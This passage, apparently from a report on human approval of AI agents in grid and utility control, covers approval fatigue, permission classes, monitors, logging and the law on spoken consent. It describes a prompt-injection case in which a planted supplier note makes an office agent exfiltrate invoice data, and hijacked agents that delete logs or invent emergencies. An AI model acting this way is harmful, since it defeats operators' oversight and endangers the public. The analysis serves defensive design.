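Browser makers faced this problem earlier. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9 to 23 per cent of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, which were nearly always right. When the browser warned that it could not verify a website's identity, they clicked through 70.2 per cent of the warnings in Chrome and 33 per cent in Firefox. Many of these identity warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so clicking through was not always a mistake. Chrome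 also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered the user's decision, and Akhawe and Felt found signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw often.

The look of a request also affects whether people approve it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People seemed so used to licence agreements that they blindly accepted a dialog that resembled one. Better design can undo some of this. After Google redesigned Chrome's warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

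Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless. To find out whether people were checking, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

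Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An operator responsible for a substation would presumably refuse more than 13.6 per cent, but there is little reason to think she would avoid the decline over a long session.

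Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people evidently do think about a question when it seems worth the effort. A utility could therefore ask the operator to approve a whole switching sequence as one plan, provided that the gateway still checks each step against the plan and current conditions.

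Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some people choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to the Singapore Consensus. Interrupting can work in a long programming task, but a circuit breaker opens too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

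People could instead decide in advance what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately approved 40 per cent of these excessive actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through.

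The rules did little because participants mostly avoided firm decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Fatigue cannot explain all of these approvals, since eighteen requests are hardly enough to tire anyone. Some participants may have thought the extra actions were helpful. A utility is in a better position to write firm rules because its engineers can decide on them before any requests arrive.

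For the requests that remain, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction and flagging approvals that look careless. A utility could also turn the test from the Claude Code study into a drill. The panel would occasionally show a request for the wrong breaker, which the gateway would refuse even if the operator approved it. The utility would then know how many errors its own staff catch and when in a shift they start missing them.

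### Three classes of action

The clearest published scheme for sorting an agent's actions in OT is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, proposes that a command from an agent carry up to five things:

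1. The identity of the agent, in a form that the gateway can verify.
2. The principal on whose authority the agent acts.
3. A grant from the principal that names the equipment and the operation, has an expiry time and can be revoked.
4. A receipt showing that a named person decided on this action when it was about to happen.
5. A record sufficient to attribute the action afterwards, in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

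The number of these a command needs depends on what it could do. "Observe" covers reading the state of the process and needs only the agent's identity and the record, though a utility may leave reads out of the scheme. "Adjust" covers changes within safe limits approved in advance. It needs everything except the receipt, which Morrison recommends but does not require. "State-change" covers actions that affect safety or reliability, such as operating a breaker, and needs all five.

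The gateway must refuse a command if anything its class requires is missing, expired, revoked or impossible to check. It must not move an action to a lower class to avoid a requirement.

The scheme is far from a standard. Morrison was the only author of the July 2026 version, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Morrison and Whiteside (2026) published a revision on 31 August and reported that there were still no interoperable implementations. They also do not specify how the five items would be sent with a DNP3 or Modbus command. A utility can already use the classes to sort its actions, but it would have to build the enforcement itself.

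Morrison leaves the sorting to each plant's hazard analysis. For six actions, the result might look like this:

| Action by the agent | Class | Approval each time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current on line 4 | Observe | None |
| Raise a pump's speed within its agreed range | Adjust | None |
| Open breaker 12 | State-change | The operator |
| Close breaker 12 after repairs on line 4 | State-change | The operator and the leader of the repair crew |
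| Raise a chemical dose above its normal limit | State-change | Two people qualified in water treatment |
| Make an emergency stop | State-change, but hard to place | The operator, if there is time |

The scheme requires only one person's decision for a state-change, so the second approvers in the table are an addition to it. Emergency stops are hard to classify because they can be triggered in two ways. If the plant's own shutdown system trips on high pressure, the scheme does not apply. But if an agent concludes from a camera image that the plant should stop, its command is a state-change, so the scheme applies. Morrison and Whiteside list emergency stops among the actions they wrote it for.

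### Small steps that add up

Classifying actions one at a time misses their combined effect. Suppose lines 4 and 5 supply a hospital, and either can carry the whole load. The assistant asks to open the breaker on line 5 for maintenance, and the operator rightly agrees. An hour later it asks to open breaker 12 on line 4, and a different operator, who has just come on shift, also agrees. Either action alone would have been harmless, but together they cut off the hospital's power.

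The same thing can happen without any request reaching a person. If an agent may raise a pump's speed by up to 2 per cent at a time, ten steps raise it by 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). A fixed upper limit on the speed prevents this, so an "adjust" permission should specify a range as well as a step size. That limit would not prevent a bad combination of speed, pressure and valve position, each within its own range. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system for AI agents, describes attackers who exploit this by combining permitted operations to produce an effect that nobody permitted.

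Hossain and colleagues studied how to show such effects to the person approving. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and then ask to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 960 decisions on requests from office agents. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

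| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but there were too few participants to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

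Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the forbidden requests when half of all the requests they saw were forbidden. In a control room, forbidden requests would be rare, and people would probably let more of them through out of habit.

Software did better than the reviewers at this task. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and blocks any action that would break the user's instructions or has an incomplete history. They tested it with two small language models in 240 runs that contained planted instructions. The models carried out a forbidden action in 110 runs without the monitor and 13 with it, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. In a separate test with one of the models, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record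 of those steps.

For the hospital, the equivalent is a gateway with a record that line 5 is already out. It could block the command to open breaker 12, or the panel could show "Line 5 is out of service. Opening breaker 12 leaves the hospital without supply." The grid simulation in *TwinGridShield* could predict that loss of supply if someone has entered the line 5 outage.

### A second person

The military and the nuclear industry use a two-person rule for actions that no single person should be able to take. In the control centres for US Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Some nuclear facilities allow people into sensitive areas only in pairs, and the two must keep each other in sight. Both people must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act.

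The industrial security standard *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), Part 3-3 of IEC 62443, includes dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process, but only at the highest of its four security levels. A utility should check whether its equipment supports dual approval. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a software base for industrial products, lists it as not applicable in its assessment against a sister standard for components, which suggests that whoever builds on the platform has to provide the feature.

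Against a dishonest operator, the benefit is plain, because she now needs an accomplice. Against honest mistakes, it depends on how independently the two people think. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and the second simply follows the first in a share c of cases. The share that both miss is

m × (c + (1 − c) × m).

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors and decide independently, both miss 1 per cent. If the second copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, both miss 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5 per cent. The second reviewer then catches fewer than half of the errors that the first missed.

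Adding a second reviewer helps even less when reviewers are tired. Two independent people who each catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, like the testers in the Claude Code study, would together miss about 75 per cent. A second signature also adds delay and increases wrongful refusals. If each person wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good requests, the pair will refuse nearly 10 per cent.

Two operators looking at the same panel are likely to make the same mistake, especially if the second sees that the first has approved. It would be better to hide the first answer until both have decided, and better still to choose approvers who know different things. For example, when a breaker is about to be closed after repairs, the operator knows the state of the grid and the crew leader knows whether everyone is off the line, and neither can learn what the other knows by studying a screen.

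An automated check can serve as a second reviewer, but it may miss many of the same dangerous commands as a person. In Anthropic's study, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6 per cent overall but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5 per cent, so their errors were not independent of the software's. Adding a person to the check raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

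This supports using the automated check more than it counts against human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A utility could let the check block the assistant's actions but never approve them. The operator would then see fewer bad requests and still decide on any that the check didn't block.

### When there is no time to ask

An engineer could fairly say that if every state change requires approval, someone will sooner or later die waiting for it. Suppose a worker is caught in a conveyor, and an agent watching the camera asks permission to stop the motor. The operator needs ten seconds to look up, read the panel and touch her key, and the worker may be dead by then.

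The objection applies mainly to events that unfold over seconds and to those that the plant's automatic protection does not recognise, which excludes many emergencies. When a line short-circuits, a protective relay typically opens the breaker in a fraction of a second, and nobody would suggest requiring a person's approval first. An overloaded line may take minutes to overheat, which leaves time for an approval.

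**Safety functions need no approval.** Under Morrison's scheme, no safety function may depend on the five items, and automatic shutdowns must work even when every network is down. Morrison and Whiteside criticise a competing draft that requires commands to a safety device to be rejected if the agent's trust level is too low. They argue that this would disable the protection just when the identity systems are failing.

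They are right to exempt a shutdown that acts on its own measurements. But an agent might send a command that changes the shutdown threshold or switches the protection off, as the attackers in 2026 did with shutdown and alarm logic. Such a command should need the strictest approval. The exemption is safe only if it is limited to what the safety function does by itself.

The exemption also does not help the worker unless a sensor on the conveyor detects the accident. If the camera is reliable enough to stop the motor without human approval, engineers should test it and build it into the safety function, without a language model in between. Otherwise, the worker's best protection is still a stop button or cord within reach, wired directly to the motor.

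A utility can give the agent standing permission for fast actions that are known to be safe. For example, a hazard analysis might show that stopping a particular conveyor does no harm in any state of the plant. The utility could then put that stop in the "adjust" class, so the agent could act at once. A false alarm would interrupt production for a few minutes.

The same reasoning does not work for every stop. Stopping a cooling pump can destroy the equipment it cools, and an excavator with a full bucket needs a planned stop, as the simulation showed. A rule that agents may always stop equipment would also help an attacker who wants to cause a blackout. Emergencies also tend to push a process out of its normal range, where permissions based on that range no longer apply. Advance approval therefore works mainly for emergencies that somebody has thought through.

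**Emergency override.** A person has to be able to set the rules aside in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Morrison's scheme doesn't provide for this when an agent is acting, because the gateway must refuse every state-change without a valid receipt. The operator can still act from her own console. IEC 62443-3-3, from its third security level up, also includes a supervisor's override that suspends the normal limits on people's permissions for a set time or sequence of events. The standard's login rules must not hinder emergency actions either.

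If the utility wants an override for the agent as well, a person should have to start it with a physical act, such as turning the spring-loaded key switch. The override should cover only named equipment for a few minutes, and someone who was not involved should review every use. Similarly, a hospital may let a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency, then checks the reason later.

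Reviewing an emergency override afterwards discourages misuse, but it cannot undo the harm if the override cut power to a ventilator. A hijacked agent could also invent an emergency, and an operator who believes it will use the override key in good faith. Whenever there is time, she should therefore confirm the emergency through something the agent does not control, such as a separate alarm or a telephone call. The utility should track how often staff use the key. If they use it every week, they are probably getting round slow approvals, and the ordinary limits need changing. Reviewers should also look for emergencies in which someone waited for approval and should not have.

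Refusing a command can be dangerous. Suppose water is rising behind a dam, the connection to the head office has failed, and the agent asks to open a spillway gate. The operator approves, but the gateway can no longer check whether the agent's grant is still valid. Under Morrison's rules the gateway must refuse, and the water keeps rising. Morrison acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this by making a valid command impossible to check. Keeping copies of the keys and the list of withdrawn grants at the site makes such refusals rarer, but the copies eventually go out of date.

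The refusal is tolerable if someone at the dam can open the gate by hand, but dangerous if the owner has removed the night staff because the agent runs the site. Before an owner sets a gateway to refuse commands, it needs to know who would carry out each critical action instead and how long they would take to get there.

The owner should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a request. For breaker 12, the sensible default is to leave it as it is. For the spillway, it may be to open the gate once the water passes a certain level. Silence is not approval, so the authority to open the gate has to come from a rule the owner has already adopted. A float switch and a conventional controller can carry out such a rule without an agent.

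The connection may also fail after the gateway has sent the command, so nobody knows whether the gate moved. Morrison and Whiteside require the gateway to record this outcome as unresolved, rather than as performed or refused, and to obtain a new human decision before trying again. Getting that decision takes time while the water is rising, but if the command was to open the gate by a further 20 per cent and the first attempt worked, an automatic second attempt would double the increase and send more water downstream than intended.

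## Logs, and whether a spoken yes binds in law

Weeks after breaker 12 opened, a factory that lost power may ask the utility who ordered the switching. The operator says she never approved it, but the assistant's supplier says she did. The utility has to settle this from its records. Whether her "yes" has any legal force depends on statutes written mostly for online sales and telephone contracts.

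### Two entries for the same event

A useful record shows what issued the command, for which principal and under which permission. It also shows who approved it and how, what information the system gave that person, what then ran, and when each step happened. The table compares two invented entries for breaker 12.

| What an investigator needs | Short entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Operator account | Voice assistant, under its own certificate |
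| Principal | Missing | Operator on shift, staff number 31 |
| Permission | Missing | Grant 882: open breaker 12, valid until 14:40 |
| Approval | Missing | The spoken word "yes"; no key, no button, no check of the speaker |
| What the operator saw or heard | Missing | Spoken question: "Line 4 is overloaded. Shall I open breaker 12?" Nothing on the panel |
| What ran | Open | Breaker 12, Northfield substation, open; controller confirmed |
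| Times | 14:31 | Question 14:31:02.0; "yes" 14:31:05.4; command 14:31:06.1; confirmation 14:31:06.3 |
| Other activity | Missing | Operator's telephone in use from 14:28 to 14:33, recording 5520 |

The short entry is incomplete, and it is also misleading: the assistant used the operator's account, so it looks as if she opened the breaker herself. With the full entry, the investigator can find the telephone recording. Suppose her colleague asks in the recording, at 14:31:04.6, whether he may send a crew to another substation, and her "yes" 0.8 seconds later is plainly an answer to him. If the utility had required a signed approval, the entry would contain her signature and the record she signed, and the investigator would not need the recording.

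Refused and unanswered requests belong in the log too, because one approval after 20 refusals looks very different from one approval on its own. To find out why the assistant asked, an investigator needs the alarm messages and documents it had read, since any of them could have contained a planted instruction.

### Protecting the log

Software can make a log append-only by refusing edits to old entries, but whoever administers the server can usually get round it. Hash chaining makes such edits visible. Each entry carries a digest computed from its own text and the digest before it:

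hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. An intruder who controls the server could recompute them all, so the utility should copy the latest digest at short intervals to a place the intruder can't reach, such as a server at another company. With a copy every minute, nobody can rewrite or delete anything older than about a minute without leaving a mismatch with the copied digests.

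The chain shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the system wrote it, not that the entry was true, so it matters which software writes the log. The AI agent should have no write access, because a hijacked agent could invent an approval or destroy evidence, like the update agent that deleted a firewall's logs. The policy service should record the approval, and the gateway should record the command and the result. The agent's own account of its reasons can be useful, but it belongs in a separate file so that nobody mistakes it for the log.

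The gateway should log each command before sending it and add the outcome afterwards. If it logged both at the end, a crash before then could leave a breaker open with no record of the order. If it can't write to the log, it should refuse the assistant's commands, since the operator can still use her own console.

Clock error limits what an investigator can prove from the log. If each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when their timestamps differ by more than 2ε. The colleague's question and the operator's "yes" are 0.8 seconds apart, so the telephone recorder and the gateway must each be accurate to within 0.4 seconds. If the telephone clock were a second fast, the "yes" would seem to come before the question.

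### What utilities have to record

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires utilities to log at least successful logins, failed logins and other failed access attempts, and malicious code on the more important control systems of the North American grid. The logs are meant for detecting and investigating intrusions, so the standard doesn't require them to include control commands. A utility could comply and have no entry for the opening of breaker 12. Supervisory systems usually keep their own lists of commands, but the standard doesn't require those lists to name the person or agent behind each one.

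At high-impact sites and medium-impact control centres, utilities must keep the required logs for at least 90 days where the equipment allows it. They must keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years, but that evidence only has to show that they kept 90 days of logs. The logs themselves may therefore be gone when a customer complains in the fourth month.

The standard also makes allowances for old devices, and NERC still counts a utility as compliant if a device cannot log an event. Where operators share an account, the utility must know who has permission to use it. That narrows a log entry for "operator account" to a handful of people, and door records showing who was in the room may narrow it further.

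A replacement, CIP-007-7.1, takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC had proposed letting utilities decide for themselves when a system cannot meet certain requirements, without reporting it. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC accepted the exception but ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make utilities report each use and submit yearly totals. One group of commenters named ordinary equipment that cannot meet the requirements, including door control panels and satellite clocks, which many sites use to set the time in their logs.

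IEC 62443 covers more kinds of event. Under Part 3-3, a control system records access, faulty requests, control system events, backups and configuration changes, each with a time, source, category, type, identifier and result. It sets no retention period, so owners need enough storage for whatever their policies and local laws demand. The protection of the records depends on the security level:

| Security level | What it adds |
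|---|---|
| 1 | Basic records, and an alert when logging fails |
| 2 | Protection of the records against changes and deletion |
| 3 | Synchronised clocks, one system-wide log, and proof of which person acted |
| 4 | Write-once storage, and proof of which program or device acted |

A plant at level 3 may therefore be able to prove what an employee did but not what an AI agent did. An owner who connects an agent should ask for that part of level 4 even if the rest of the plant stays at a lower level.

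The logging program in the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP, unrelated to NERC's CIP standards), for example, stamps each record with the time on the device's own clock, so the timestamps are wrong if the clock is wrong. The owner can set the program to suspend logging or even halt the device when storage runs out. Halting a pump controller because its log is full would rarely be sensible, and sending copies to a central server avoids having to choose.

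Other equipment leaves logging to the rest of the plant. SEW-Eurodrive, which makes motor drives, tells owners in *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)* to handle security records at system level. For such equipment, the gateway's log may be the only one that connects a command to an approval. A draft amendment to the component standard, ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the standard's clauses on logging, timestamps and proof of who acted.

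### What a voice recording proves

A recording shows which words reached a particular microphone, and in what order. It is better evidence than anyone's memory, but what it shows depends heavily on which microphone was used. In the breaker 12 case, the room microphone picked up the assistant's question and then the operator's "yes", which sounds like a normal approval. The telephone recording has the same "yes" after a different question. An investigator needs both recordings, and can align them by the sound of the "yes" even if their clocks differ.

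An audio recording does not show what was on the operator's screen or whether she was looking at it. Voice cloning has also weakened recordings as proof of identity. An impostor can produce an approval in her voice, and an operator who regrets a genuine approval can claim that somebody cloned her voice. She would find it much harder to disown a signature from a hardware key.

Audio files are easy to edit. The recorder can compute a digest of each file when the call ends and send it to the log, so that later edits can be detected. The utility should also keep the recordings for as long as the log entries that refer to them, or an entry may cite "recording 5520" after that file has been deleted.

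### Three meanings of "binding"

People who ask whether a spoken "yes" is binding may mean any of three things:

1. The machine will act on it.
2. The organisation is answerable for what follows.
3. A court will enforce it against the speaker or her employer.

The operator's "yes" was binding in the first sense, because the breaker opened. This depends only on how someone configured the software.

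It was also binding in the second sense, even though she never approved anything. NERC's standards place duties on a "Responsible Entity", which its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* defines as the registered organisation that must implement and comply with a requirement. The regulator therefore holds the utility responsible, whether the operator, the speech recogniser or the language model made the mistake.

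The third sense hardly arises inside a control room, because an operator who approves a switching action isn't making a contract with her employer's software. It does arise when a utility's AI agent deals with outsiders. Suppose the agent phones the manager of a cold store and offers $2,000 if the store cuts its electricity use for two hours. When she says "yes", she both makes a contract and triggers a control action, because the agent then switches off the compressors remotely.

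### Contracts with an electronic agent

In the United States, the main law for such a deal is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, a program that acts without a person's review is an electronic agent. UETA also allows a sound, such as a recorded "yes", to serve as an electronic signature, but only if the person made or adopted it with the intent to sign.

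Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*). An agent and a person can also form one, for example when the person does something she is free to refuse and knows, or has reason to know, that it will make the agent complete the deal. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, adds that ordinary contract law determines the terms.

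If the cold store manager heard the offer and answered it, she had "reason to know" what her "yes" would do. If she was talking to a forklift driver and missed the offer, she had no such reason, and the company would struggle to show a contract on this basis. The test concerns what the speaker could have known, which cannot be determined from a speech recogniser's output.

Section 10 deals with mistakes. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* gives the basic rule that an individual may avoid the effect of her own error in dealing with an electronic agent. Under the model act, she may do so if the agent belongs to someone else and gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it.

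Suppose the manager says "ten" when she means "two" and the agent shuts off the compressors for ten hours without repeating the figure. She can probably get out of the deal by reporting the mistake and returning the $2,000, but the food will already have thawed. The statute is written for transactions that the parties can undo, and a physical action may cause damage that no refund covers.

Virginia has a similar rule in a separate statute on computer information. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer defenses* protects consumers when the system gave them no reasonable way to detect and correct or avoid an error. Both rules give companies a further reason to use readback. If a company's agent asks "ten hours, from 14:00 to midnight, is that right?", it is harder for the customer to get out of the contract by claiming an error.

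### Proof of consent by telephone

US telephone regulation has a longer history with spoken consent. Slamming is the practice of switching a customer to another telephone company without permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) processed 20,154 complaints about it in 1998, according to its *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025). The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 64.1120, forbids a company to submit a switch without proof of consent. Accepted forms of proof include written authorisation and oral authorisation obtained by an independent third party.

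*Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, an unofficial copy, defines an "independent" verifier as one that the telephone company does not own, manage, control or direct, that has no financial incentive to confirm orders, and that works in a physically separate place. The verifier must also obtain identifying data, such as the customer's date of birth. Under the full rule, the verifier establishes that the person on the line is authorised to make the change, wants to make it, and understands that it is a change of company. The verifier records the whole call, and the company keeps the recording for two years.

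This comes close to the first four of the six premises behind a spoken approval. The argument for the separation also resembles the argument for a policy service that the AI agent can't influence, because in both cases the party that wants the "yes" should not certify it.

A recording can meet the rule's formal requirements and still fail to prove authorisation. Fifteen customers complained that a company called USTLD had switched them without authorisation, and it responded with recordings of third-party verification. FCC staff reviewed the recordings and still found violations. They wrote that switching companies "differs from merely making changes" to a customer's service. The customers may well have said "yes", but the question had not made clear what they were agreeing to.

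The Telemarketing Sales Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar approach to payments. A seller can rely on recorded spoken authorisation for payment methods that lack the legal protections of credit and debit cards. The recording must show that the customer received details such as the amount and date of the charge, so a "yes" alone is not enough.

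The slamming rules may soon be loosened. The FCC reported no complaints describing a slam in 2025 and asked whether the rules were still necessary. Its proposal would replace the detailed methods with "procedures reasonably designed" to verify consent (JSI's *FCC Proposes Modernizing Slamming and Truth-in-Billing Rules*). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that verification was unnecessary, because far fewer people now have a separate long-distance company to switch. The FCC was still filing paperwork on the existing rules in January 2026 (FCC's *Implementation of the Subscriber Carrier Selection Changes Provisions* (2026)).

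### "Can you hear me?"

In March 2017, the FCC warned Americans about callers who asked "Can you hear me?" (Francis, 2017, *FCC warns consumers about new 'Yes' phone scam*). The fear was that the caller would record the "yes" and use it to authorise charges. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a consumer organisation, counted more than 4,500 such calls, according to WNYC's *Can You Hear Me?*.

Journalists who looked for victims did not find any. Kim LaCapria of the fact-checking site Snopes asked the BBB, the FTC and the Consumer Federation of America for documented cases, and none had confirmed one when she published. ATTN:'s *New phone scam making rounds* found no reports in the BBB's public database that matched the alleged scheme. It noted that the surge in reports began on 26 January 2017, the day a CBS story appeared. The home health aide in WNYC's story had a different problem, since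 the callers apparently used her number to disguise their own. In Australia, AAP FactCheck (2019) rated the claim false and reported no case that an authority had confirmed.

Two years of publicity produced no confirmed loss, which is roughly what the law would lead one to expect. A bare "yes" contains no price, product or date, and would fail as proof of consent under both the slamming rule and the Telemarketing Sales Rule. The lack of confirmed losses doesn't prove that nobody lost money, because some victims may not have noticed a small charge, and the database was open to anyone, which made it a poor way to find fraud.

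The scheme would work much better against a machine. The breaker 12 assistant did not ask for a third party, a date of birth or a description of the deal, so a recorded "yes" that was worthless against a telephone customer would have been enough to open the breaker.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses AI in infrastructure more directly. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) sets out the text with this year's amendments.

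Under the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) and the deployer (here the utility) must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, about twice NERC's 90 days. For critical infrastructure, however, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a compliant log could omit what the operator saw.

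The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The utility must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so a single operator may oversee an AI system at a power station.

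These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), and those for high-risk AI embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*).

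It is uncertain whether the breaker 12 assistant would count as a safety component. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the term covers a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An assistant that can cut off a hospital seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's introductory text describes the infrastructure category more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is monitoring water pressure. An assistant for routine switching does not fit that description well, so a supplier could argue that the high-risk rules don't apply.

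### Who answers for a misheard command

Who is responsible depends on which rules apply. Under North American grid rules, the utility is responsible for any breach of a reliability standard. Under the AI Act, if it applies, the provider is responsible if people cannot properly oversee the system, and the utility is responsible if the overseer is untrained or logs are missing. In a contract dispute under UETA, a company may lose the deal if its agent gave the customer no chance to correct a mistake. None of these rules makes the operator personally liable for something she said to a colleague, though her employer may blame her if the only record is "operator account, open".

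The law barely addresses the approval itself. COM-002-4 requires readback between people but not between a person and a machine. CIP-007-6 doesn't require a record of who approved a command. UETA covers when a person's words form a contract, not when they authorise a breaker to open. The AI Act requires human oversight without defining what counts as an approval.

These rules also don't settle who compensates the factory that lost power. A court would have to turn to the factory's supply contract and the general law on negligence and defective products. It would probably ask whether the utility took reasonable care, which would be hard to show if the utility allowed a breaker to be opened on a single unverified spoken yes.

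A utility can close some of these gaps itself before it installs an assistant. It can adopt an operating rule that speech alone never authorises a change to the state of equipment. Its contract with the supplier can specify whose log counts in a dispute, how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts, and who pays if the speech recogniser registers an "okay" that nobody said.
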